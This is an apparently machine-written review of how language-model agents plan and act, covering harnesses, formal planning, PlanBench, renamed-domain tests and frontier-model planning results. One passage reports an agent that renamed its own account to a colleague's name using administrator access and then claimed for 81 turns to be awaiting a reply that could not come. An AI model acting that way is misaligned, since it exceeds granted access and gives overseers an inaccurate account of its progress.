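# Reliability of AI agents that plan and act with language models

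## How a language-model agent plans and acts

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text, to pursue a goal over many steps. The model chooses a step, and ordinary software carries it out through a tool such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. The software then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Companies use these agents to write and repair software, handle customers' bookings and refunds, and search for information, sometimes with nobody watching the individual steps. Their reliability depends partly on whether the model can make a sensible plan, and partly on whether the whole system carries out that plan on every run without doing damage.

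Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* calls a system that uses a language model an agent only if the model directs its own steps. If a programmer has fixed the order of steps beforehand, the guide calls the system a workflow. Letting the model choose the steps is useful when nobody can predict how many a task will need, but it also means that nobody has checked the steps before the agent takes them.

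### The loop

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a return flight from Lisbon to Oslo on fixed dates, with one checked bag, for at most €300. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic documents the same cycle for its own coding agent, Claude Code. A booking agent would work the same way. The software first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of each tool, the limits on what the agent may do, and the traveller's request. From this the model produces either a final message or a request for a tool. Here it might produce a line of reasoning (compare total prices, bag included) and then a request to search for flights. The software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, one flight at €270 and another at €280. Given the longer prompt, the model requests the baggage terms. The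 €280 fare includes a bag, but the €270 fare charges €45 extra for one, which brings it to €315 and over the limit. The model requests payment for the €280 flight, receives a confirmation, and produces a message to the traveller.

The loop ends when the model sends a final message without requesting a tool, whether or not the booking has been made. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing them, distinguishes the final message from the outcome using its own example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Developers often also cap the number of rounds, which stops a run that would otherwise go on indefinitely but doesn't check whether the agent succeeded either.

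The loop usually alternates between thoughts, actions and observations, a form that comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step *t*, the agent has a context cₜ, the record of its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). *ReAct* expands the set of possible actions to include any piece of language. An ordinary action, such as a search, interacts with the outside world and brings back an observation. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, and cₜ₊₁ is just cₜ with the thought added. Once the model has produced the thought "the total is €270", that sentence is part of the input to every later step, alongside what the airline's system actually returned.

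Yao and colleagues also compared their loop with a model that reasoned without tools. They hand-labelled 200 runs on questions whose answers require several Wikipedia passages, half from each system, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures in the loop. Faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of the loop's failures, against 16% without tools, and this included runs that kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of the loop's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The loop was slightly less accurate on these questions (27.4% against 29.4%) but more accurate on a fact-checking test (60.9% against 56.3%). The model in that experiment, Google's PaLM, is long obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Still, only a system with a loop can get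 stuck in it or be misled by a poor observation.

### What the harness does

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It finds the same seven parts in every harness, including the loop, the tools, memory management, and the permissions that determine which actions the agent may take freely, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. The smallest harness in the study, mini-SWE-agent, covers all seven in roughly 100 lines of code, with one tool and a limit on cost and steps, while Claude Code has 43 tools. Barbaste and colleagues judge that the large systems differ from mini-SWE-agent more in safety, recovery and cost control than in task completion.

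*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) puts controlling what the model sees first among the harness's jobs. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can process at once, and a long run can fill it. Codex handles this by replacing the history with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of its hosted agent service, warns that irreversible choices about what to keep can cause failures, because it is hard to know which details later steps will need. If the shortened history of the Oslo booking omits the checked bag, the agent may buy the wrong ticket even if it carries out every remaining step correctly.

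Permissions have similar gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. A travel-booking agent built the same way would have a spending cap only if the payment tool's developer had included one.

A harness can also suit one model and not the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context window filled, so it added a reset to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, which made the reset useless. A test score therefore applies to a particular pairing of model and harness, and may not hold if either changes.

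### Planning, execution and knowledge

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate three things that a task like the Oslo booking requires. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, execution is carrying them out, and knowledge is information about the steps and how to combine them. In their example, an agent also has to choose a flight. It plans to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. At each step, the agent retrieves a piece of information and combines it with what it has so far.

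The traveller could end up with the €315 flight through a lapse in any of them. The model may lack the information that some fares exclude luggage, so the agent never checks the baggage fee. The model may have that information but produce a plan that puts payment before the baggage check. Or the plan may be sound, but the agent looks up the bag fee, finds that it is €45, and still carries €270 forward as the total. The traveller pays the same amount in each case, but the remedies differ, because giving an agent more facts will not help if it loses track of a sum.

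Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason or plan. To isolate execution, they give a model the plan and the knowledge it needs. Execution is harder to separate from planning in a working agent, because the plan is seldom a finished document. Codex includes a tool that lets the model write down and update a task plan, but a plan may also exist only as scattered thoughts that the model revises after each observation.

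### Plans in the formal sense

Computer scientists studied planning long before language models, and they have an exact definition of a correct plan. A planning problem starts from a state, which is a set of facts that hold at a given moment. Each action *a* has preconditions, pre(a), which are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it. It also has effects, which are the facts it adds, add(a), and the facts it removes, del(a). The action is allowed in state *s* if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the new state s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is valid if every action is allowed when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

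Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains that a PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file defines the types of objects, the relations between them and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The paper gives the example of a truck that must take a package from Paris to London. If the truck and package both start in Paris, a valid plan is as follows:

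| Action | What must hold beforehand | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | Truck and package are in the same city | Truck in Paris, package on truck |
| Drive to London | Truck is in Paris; a road connects the cities | Truck in London, package on truck |
| Unload the package | Package is on the truck | Truck in London, package in London |

If the first two actions are swapped, the plan becomes "Drive to London, load the package, unload it." This is good English and uses only real actions, but the plan fails at its second step because the package is still in Paris. A person skimming a plan of two hundred steps could easily miss this error, but a program can find it by stepping through the states. Corrêa and colleagues use such a program, called VAL, to check each plan that a language model produces. The check is necessary because a language model, unlike a classical planner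 (a search program built for these problems), comes with no guarantee that its plans are valid or that it will find a plan where one exists.

Nobody has written a complete domain file for booking a flight to Oslo. Some preconditions are obvious, such as a free seat and a working card. The agent discovers others only when something fails, such as when a payment page rejects the passenger's name. Another customer may also take the last seat between the search and the purchase. In the truck problem, by contrast, the file contains everything relevant and every action has exactly its stated effects. Success on PDDL problems is therefore good evidence of planning ability, but much weaker evidence of how well an agent will perform when it has to discover the rules while it acts.

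### Errors that act on the world

A traveller who gets a wrong fare from a chatbot can look it up elsewhere, but when an agent gets the fare wrong, its later steps build on the error. The agent rules out the €280 flight as too expensive, then selects and pays for the other one, and each step follows sensibly from the one before. How quickly small error rates add up over a long task can be calculated, but there is some dispute about the answer.

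Payment also changes something outside the program. If the ticket is non-refundable, noticing the mistake afterwards does not help much, and restoring the agent to an earlier saved state does not return the money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a restored agent may also repeat actions that have already gone through, including payments. Conventional software guards against this by attaching a key to each request, so that the receiving system can discard duplicates. But a language model writes its request afresh each time, and the second version may differ enough that the key no longer matches, leaving the traveller with two tickets.

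Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over chat where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. Resetting the agent would not have undone the name change.

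*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the standard engineering definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Suppose the airline's search tool labels fares without luggage as "total price". The label is the fault, the €270 recorded in the agent's context as the full cost is the error, and the purchase at €315 is the failure.

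A fault can lie dormant, as the misleading label does when the traveller has no bag. Many errors never become failures. For example, the €270 flight may sell out before the agent selects it, or a spending cap may block the payment. One component's failure is a fault for the next, so the agent's trouble starts when the search tool fails to return a correct total. The step at which a run visibly goes wrong may therefore be far from the step that needs fixing.

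### Accuracy and reliability

Most tests of agents report accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, averaged over runs. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent behaves, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It is broader than the older definition by Avižienis and colleagues, which limits reliability to "continuity of correct service" and treats safety as a separate attribute. The broader definition has the advantage of covering most of what a person would want to know before giving an agent their credit card.

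Accuracy alone doesn't show how far an agent can be relied on. Suppose two booking agents each succeed nine times in ten. One fails only on trips with several stops, and always fails on those, so a travel company can send those trips to its staff. The other fails with no discernible pattern, so the company has to check every booking. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a badly formatted itinerary from a deleted customer database, and it can overstate how reliable an agent is at a job it has to do repeatedly. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each run has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

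How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its actions before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. For example, a traveller who approves each payment can tolerate an occasional bad suggestion.

Researchers disagree about how capable and reliable current agents are. Sceptics hold that language models reproduce patterns in text, so a fluent plan doesn't show that the model can reason through its steps. Corrêa and colleagues counter that the latest models can plan, and that the strongest now rival the best specialised planners on formal problems. Rabanser and colleagues maintain that reliability is separate from ability and has improved far less.

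## The case that fluent plans do not show understanding

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues with Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and other colleagues that a language model can produce text that reads like a plan without doing any planning. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument in full. Training teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people have written. That text includes many wedding schedules, recipes and packing lists, so the model learns what plans look like, including which actions belong together and which usually come first. But predicting the next token doesn't require checking whether an action's preconditions hold in the current state or whether a later step undoes an earlier one. If the steps of a generated plan come in a workable order, the sceptics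 think it is because the model has drawn on similar plans in its training text, which they call approximate retrieval.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that models contain extensive knowledge about the available actions. They think other researchers have mistaken this knowledge for the ability to combine actions without conflicts, because many tasks make combining them trivial. For example, hardly anyone carries out a wedding plan exactly as written, so nobody notices if it has the florist arriving before the hall opens. Some tests have a single goal or let the agent undo any mistake. In others, a person keeps pointing out errors until the plan works, which means the person has done much of the planning. The paper also mentions travel guides, mostly extracted from language models, that disappointed buyers who took them for usable plans.

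Another argument is based on computing time. A model uses the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. Some yes-or-no questions in logic have no upper limit on the work they may require, yet a model that answers immediately answers them as quickly as any other question. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the model can't be reasoning its way to the answer. This argument is persuasive for a model that answers immediately, but much less so for one that first produces thousands of tokens of working.

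### A plausible plan that fails

The test sceptics most often use is Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down, or stack it on another block. It must be empty to lift a block, and it can only lift or stack onto a block with nothing on top.

Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block is beside them. The goal is to stack blue on yellow and yellow on red.

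| Step | Plausible plan | Valid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack red from blue | Unstack red from blue |
| 2 | Put red on the table | Put red on the table |
| 3 | Pick up blue | Pick up yellow |
| 4 | Stack blue on yellow | Stack yellow on red |
| 5 | Pick up yellow (fails: blue is on it) | Pick up blue |
| 6 | Stack yellow on red | Stack blue on yellow |

The two plans contain the same six actions. The plausible plan takes the goals in the order the request lists them and meets the first after four steps, but yellow is then no longer free to move, so the second goal is blocked. Starting with the second goal also fails. The hand can put yellow on red immediately, but blue is then at the bottom of a three-block tower. A working plan must start on one goal, complete the other, and then finish the one it started.

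This is the kind of interaction between subgoals that Kambhampati and colleagues have in mind. They report that when they relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with each other, models guessed executable plans more often. One would expect this result from a system that picks suitable actions but orders them poorly.

### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned such problems into an automatic test with roughly 26,250 prompts. Each prompt begins with the full rules of the domain, so a model can't fail merely because it wasn't told what an action requires. A solved example usually follows, and then a new problem. Software translates the model's English answer back into formal actions for a validator to check. There are eight kinds of test. In some, the model must produce a plan or an optimal one. In others, it must judge whether a given plan would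 work, predict what state it would lead to, or change it after something unexpected happens.

The validator accepts any plan that works, even an inefficient one. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 took six steps to solve a problem that needs four, because it also moved a red block that didn't need to move, and the plan still counted as a success.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. Results varied widely. GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks after seeing one worked example, and 14% of problems in a delivery domain called Logistics. Prompting it to write out the state before and after every action raised its Blocksworld score only to about 36%. The older GPT-3 solved 20% of the test set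 after the researchers trained it on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems. People did substantially better on the simplest domain.

The models used only actions that the prompt had listed, which fits the claim that they can select actions but not sequence them. These results are from 2023, though, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

### Changing the names

A good score on Blocksworld wouldn't have been strong evidence of understanding either, since the problem appears throughout the planning literature and a model may have seen many solutions. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore created Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the structure of the problem but replaces its vocabulary. Unstacking a block becomes "feast", putting it down becomes "succumb", picking it up becomes "attack", and stacking it becomes "overcome". A block with nothing on top has "province". The plausible plan above now begins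 with feasting red from blue and fails at the fifth step because yellow no longer has province. Another version uses random strings in place of these words.

Renaming the facts and actions in a problem does not affect a sound planner, one that returns only valid plans, because it never uses the meanings of the words. Let σ be a renaming that gives every fact and action its own new name. An action a is allowed in state s when its preconditions, pre(a), are all in s. Since pre(a) ⊆ s exactly when σ(pre(a)) ⊆ σ(s), the renaming doesn't change which actions are allowed. Their effects carry over too, so every valid plan for the old problem becomes a valid plan for the new one, with the same number of steps. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems under either vocabulary in about 0.12 seconds each.

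Renaming badly hurt GPT-4's performance. It solved 26 of the 600 renamed problems when given one worked example, and one problem without an example. When the new names were random strings, it solved 12 with an example and none without.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, then gave GPT-4 the dictionary for translating the disguised problems into ordinary ones, and it solved 10% of them. Language models are good at translation, and GPT-4 could already solve about a third of the ordinary problems. If it could combine the two abilities, it should have come close to that third by translating each problem, solving it and translating the answer back.

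I expect people would also find blocks that feast and crave harder, but the human comparison covered only the simplest domain, so we can't tell from it how much of the drop is specific to language models.

The drop does show that GPT-4's performance depended on familiar wording. That dependence itself matters for agents, because a company's internal software may well use names that don't appear in the training text.

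### o1 and its successors

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that generates a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati ran it on PlanBench within a week. Without a worked example, the results were as follows:

| Blocksworld, three to five blocks | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 35% | 97.8% |
| Mystery names | 0.2% | 52.8% |
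| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% |

The sceptics had called earlier models "approximate retrievers", but in response they said o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) sets out their remaining reservations at greater length. The names used in the problems still mattered a great deal. On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, whose shortest solutions took at least 20 steps, o1-preview's score fell to 23.6%. It also cost about $42 per hundred problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4, and its plans were still not guaranteed to be valid.

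The researchers also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. o1-preview labelled 27 of them unsolvable, produced a complete plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for 19. With random strings, it labelled only 16% of the impossible problems unsolvable and wrongly gave that label to 11.5% of the solvable ones.

Models like o1 weaken the original argument in two places. First, they can generate more tokens before answering, so their total computation can grow with the difficulty of the problem. Second, their training includes a check on their plans. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a later paper with the same short title, explain that developers now have a model attempt many problems, check the final answers with an external program, and adjust the model to make correct answers more likely. But nothing guarantees a check when the finished model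 is given a new problem.

Newer models vary widely in how well they plan with unfamiliar names, so trouble with such names is evidently not a fixed property of language models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; the revised version covers models from 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 33% of Mystery Blocksworld problems when it had to produce the plan unaided, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 97%. On a renamed version of Logistics, GPT-5.4 solved 7% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.5%.

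The low GPT-5.4 scores should be treated with some caution. GPT-5-mini graded the plans by comparing them with reference answers, and the scores it gave the same Mystery Blocksworld plans varied by six percentage points between gradings. GPT-5.4 also scored only 49% on ordinary Logistics, where o1-preview had scored 94% in 2024. The two tests differ in their samples and grading, but such a large gap in favour of the older model suggests that the set-up accounts for some of the failures.

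*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) avoids the grading problem by checking every action against a formal model that the agent can't see. The researchers wrote 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, and tested four language models over 1,800 episodes. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to submit a whole plan in advance. When agents acted step by step through tools, and one disallowed action ended the run, none solved more than 40%.

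Acting step by step should not have been harder than writing a plan, because an agent could have read the task, worked out the whole plan and then carried it out within the limit on tool calls. Instead, the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with a violated precondition. The agents identified the impossible tasks in under 10% of episodes. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. But the same models were tested on both planning and acting, and the comparison shows that a good score for written plans can overstate what an agent will do.

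### Stating a rule and applying it

A model may also state a rule correctly and then break it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this pattern after the sham villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then, when asked, says that it doesn't.

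Mancoridis and colleagues' theory of why exams work treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible example or definition as right (1) or wrong (0), with *f\** as the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions, called a keystone set, can therefore rule out all the human misunderstandings, so any person who answers the whole set correctly must have *f = f\**. If a model can misunderstand in ways that people don't, it may pass the same questions and still have *f ≠ f\**, so the exam is not a valid test of the model's understanding.

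To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, produce new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The Potemkin rate is the share of these follow-up questions that the model gets wrong. A model that guessed would get half the classification questions right, so the researchers double the error rate on that task to give guessing a score of 1.

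The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for producing examples and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification scores, so the models got about 27% of the classification examples wrong, well below the error rate expected from guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the results and halves all the rates to correct for it, but the 40% error rates on the other two tasks needed no correction.

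A better objection in the post is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The experiment had no human comparison group, so the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it remains an assumption. The post still expresses doubt that people would fail as often as the models did.

Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter entry test, in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly before they credited it with understanding the concept. Models that passed this test were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But that is a demanding standard, since someone with a 90% chance of getting each question right would answer all ten correctly only about 35% of the time.

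In another test, models produced an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1, which like o1 generates intermediate text, did so only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still tied for the worst score on the editing task, so its consistency didn't mean it could apply concepts well. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their error rates can't be assumed to apply to current models.

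### Text that looks like reasoning

Current models often produce intermediate text that resembles a check of preconditions, such as "yellow is clear, so I can pick it up". The sceptics' case would be much weaker if this text reliably recorded checks that the model had carried out, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that it need not. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to write intermediate text that is true or that leads logically to the answer.

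In one study's main experiments, researchers trained models on maze problems together with the working of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and the path it found. Since A\* follows exact rules, a program can check whether a model's intermediate text is a valid A\* search. The validity of the working was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained further models on working swapped between mazes, so that it was unrelated to the problem. Accuracy stayed high when all the working was correct and when all of it was swapped, and dipped only when they mixed the two. They infer that a consistent pattern in the working may affect accuracy more than its meaning does.

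They found something similar when they trained ordinary language models to answer questions. Models trained on right answers with wrong intermediate steps did better than models trained on right answers with right steps.

As a possible explanation, they suggest that intermediate text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *PA* that makes a correct solution more likely:

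P(the model solves *T* given *T + PA*) > P(the model solves *T* given *T* alone)

Nothing in this inequality requires *PA* to make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues present the idea as speculative.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead see strong evidence in the intermediate text that Gemini 3 Pro simulates Blocksworld problems step by step. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, they report that the model used a steady ratio of about 47 tokens of this text for every step in a problem's shortest solution. They also point to summaries in which the model lists the blocks above its target.

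The maze experiments give some reason for doubt, because the length of the text tracked difficulty on familiar kinds of maze but not on unfamiliar ones. A model trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long working for an open space with no walls. Bohnet and colleagues also saw only summaries of their model's text, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out that it was repeatedly applying a pattern. However, the models in the maze and question-answering experiments are very different from a frontier model. The swapped-working experiment shows that intermediate text can help without being meaningful, but it doesn't show how meaningful the text is in Gemini 3 Pro.

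The sceptics now accept that intermediate text may sometimes describe how a model reached its answer, but they hold that users can't count on it. They make an exception for requests to tools, because the receiving software must be able to process them and they may commit the agent to actions it can't reverse. In the flight booking, a thought that the fare includes a bag is weak evidence that the agent checked, and a request for the baggage terms followed by the airline's reply is much better evidence.

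### From failure to lack of understanding

A wrong plan may also be a failure of execution, in Sinha and colleagues' sense. PlanBench scores only the finished plan, so a model that finds the right approach but loses track of one block gets the same score as a model with no approach. People also make mistakes in long calculations even when they understand the rules.

The obfuscation test is a better argument against understanding than a low score, because it changes only the names in a problem, which shouldn't matter. But if GPT-4's sharp drop on renamed problems was evidence of retrieval, Gemini 3 Flash's 97% on such problems is evidence against it. A sceptic can reply that Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years and may have entered the training data, which is why Valmeekam and colleagues generated new random names when testing o1. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract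 problem about graphs, and Gemini 3 Pro still found many of the shortest solutions.

One version of the claim that language models merely continue text comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that they can't plan because they predict tokens and not states of the world. *From Tokens to States* (2026) replies that tokens are only a model's input and output. Researchers can read the state of the board from the internal activations of models that learned Othello or chess from written moves.

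*What's the plan?* (2026) examines whether models prepare for words they haven't yet produced. The researchers altered a model's activations to favour a particular noun as the answer to a question, and the article before the noun changed to match. This happened in all 23 models they tested, and they found similar effects in rhyming couplets. So the models do consider more than the next word. But neither result shows that a model tracks the preconditions of a twenty-step plan, which requires much more than preparing for a noun.

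No behavioural test can settle what understanding is. Two people could agree on every score in this debate and still disagree about whether the models understand anything, because one requires a certain kind of internal process and the other requires only correct answers. Mancoridis and colleagues take the second view. They define understanding as *f = f\**, meaning that the model applies a concept correctly to every possible example, but nobody can check every example.

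Someone who wants to rely on an agent can ask whether its success on tested cases predicts success on other cases, without settling whether it understands its plans. When a human travel agent explains baggage fees clearly, that is decent evidence that they will account for the fees when booking, because people who can explain them seldom ignore them. With a language model, the developer has to establish whether good explanations predict good bookings by varying the airlines, fare rules and wording, then checking the bookings it makes.

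## The case that recent models can plan

The best evidence so far that language models can plan is a study by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, first released in 2025 as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. Most of the sceptics' tests used small problems, such as Blocksworld with three to five blocks, but this study tested three language models on problems with up to 477 blocks. In 2026 they added newer models and more planners to the study, and retitled it *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

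### The competition problems

The problems come from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, where researchers test their planning programs against each other. In Miconic, for example, an elevator takes up to 470 passengers to their floors. In Sokoban, an agent pushes up to 78 boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems for each domain, 360 in all, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The new problems cover the same range of sizes as the competition's.

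Each model received the domain file, the task file, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program and run it. The validator VAL then checked the plans, and a valid plan of any length counted. For comparison, the researchers ran classical planners, including the established planner LAMA, which had up to 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core.

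| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved none of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more than the best planner in a single run, and this lead disappears when random strings replace the names. These results justify the word "rival" in the title, but not a claim that the model beats planners.

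The totals also hide large differences between domains, as the first version's results show:

| Solved, out of 45 | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
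| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA overall because of Childsnack and Spanner. On the other six domains, it solved 122 of 270 problems and LAMA solved 171. Spanner can be solved with a simple rule, which is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate where the nuts are. A similar rule for Childsnack is to make the allergic children's sandwiches before the safe ingredients run out. A model that finds the rule can apply it to a problem of any size, but LAMA has to search. Sokoban, for which no such rule is known, and Rovers both stayed mostly unsolved in the revised study.

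Gemini 2.5 Pro's small overall drop on random names is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model solved 23 more problems in four domains and 32 fewer in the other four. Renaming can't make a problem easier, so at least some of these changes must be due to chance, but one attempt per problem is too few to tell how much.

### What the results answer

Some recent models have produced valid plans of several hundred steps, which is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' argument that models choose suitable actions but can't combine them without conflicts. If a model had a 1% chance of error at each step, independently of the others, it would get a 500-step plan right less than 1% of the time. The models in the first version of the study produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps, and the revised version includes one of 1,729 steps.

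Long plans, however, are better evidence that models can track a changing state than that they can search among many alternatives. A planner can solve any Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building each tower from the bottom, which takes at most four actions per block. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, but the study didn't require it.

Tests that replace the names in a problem with random ones largely counter the claim that models only retrieve familiar solutions. GPT-4 solved almost none of the problems with random names in the sceptics' tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 64% of much larger ones. However, Gemini still recognised four of the eight domains. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use what it learned about it in training, although it still has to produce a plan for an arrangement of blocks it hasn't seen. This makes the result weaker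 evidence about domains that nobody has written about.

Capable models have also failed on some simple problems. In the 8-puzzle, for example, the player slides eight numbered tiles into order in a three-by-three frame. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5-Thinking and other models made invalid moves and looped back to earlier positions. Models kept looping even when the researchers listed the valid moves, reminded them of their previous move and told them not to repeat moves.

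Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible explanation for such uneven results. They gave eleven open models 1,040 questions about planning problems, then compared statistical accounts of which questions each model got right. The account they preferred has two abilities. The first is judging single steps, meaning whether an action is allowed and what state it leads to. The second is judging which states and actions are reachable at all, and which facts any successful plan must make true along the way. If θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's levels of the two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are a question's demands on them, then

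P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the first term and a 30% chance on the second gets the answer right less than 29% of the time.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. This would help explain the results on Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner is legal but may make the goal unreachable. However, the largest models in the experiment had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek R1's 671 billion, and the strongest models may not share this weakness.

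Another reservation is that language models are expensive to run. The GPT-5 runs cost about $100, and DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics memory, while LAMA ran within 8 GiB of ordinary memory. Corrêa and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models can replace planners. If a domain file already exists, a classical planner will usually be cheaper. Language models are more useful where no such file exists, but VAL can't check a plan without one.

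### Plans without a validator

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the problems and failed on 115. These failures did no harm in the study because the researchers used a validator, VAL, to identify them and excluded them from the solved total. An agent at work usually has no validator, and the model's output doesn't show which plans are invalid.

LAMA failed more often, on 156 problems. But when it can't find a plan in time, it returns nothing, so its user knows to try something else. A user who carried out every plan from Gemini would discover most of the bad ones only when something went wrong.

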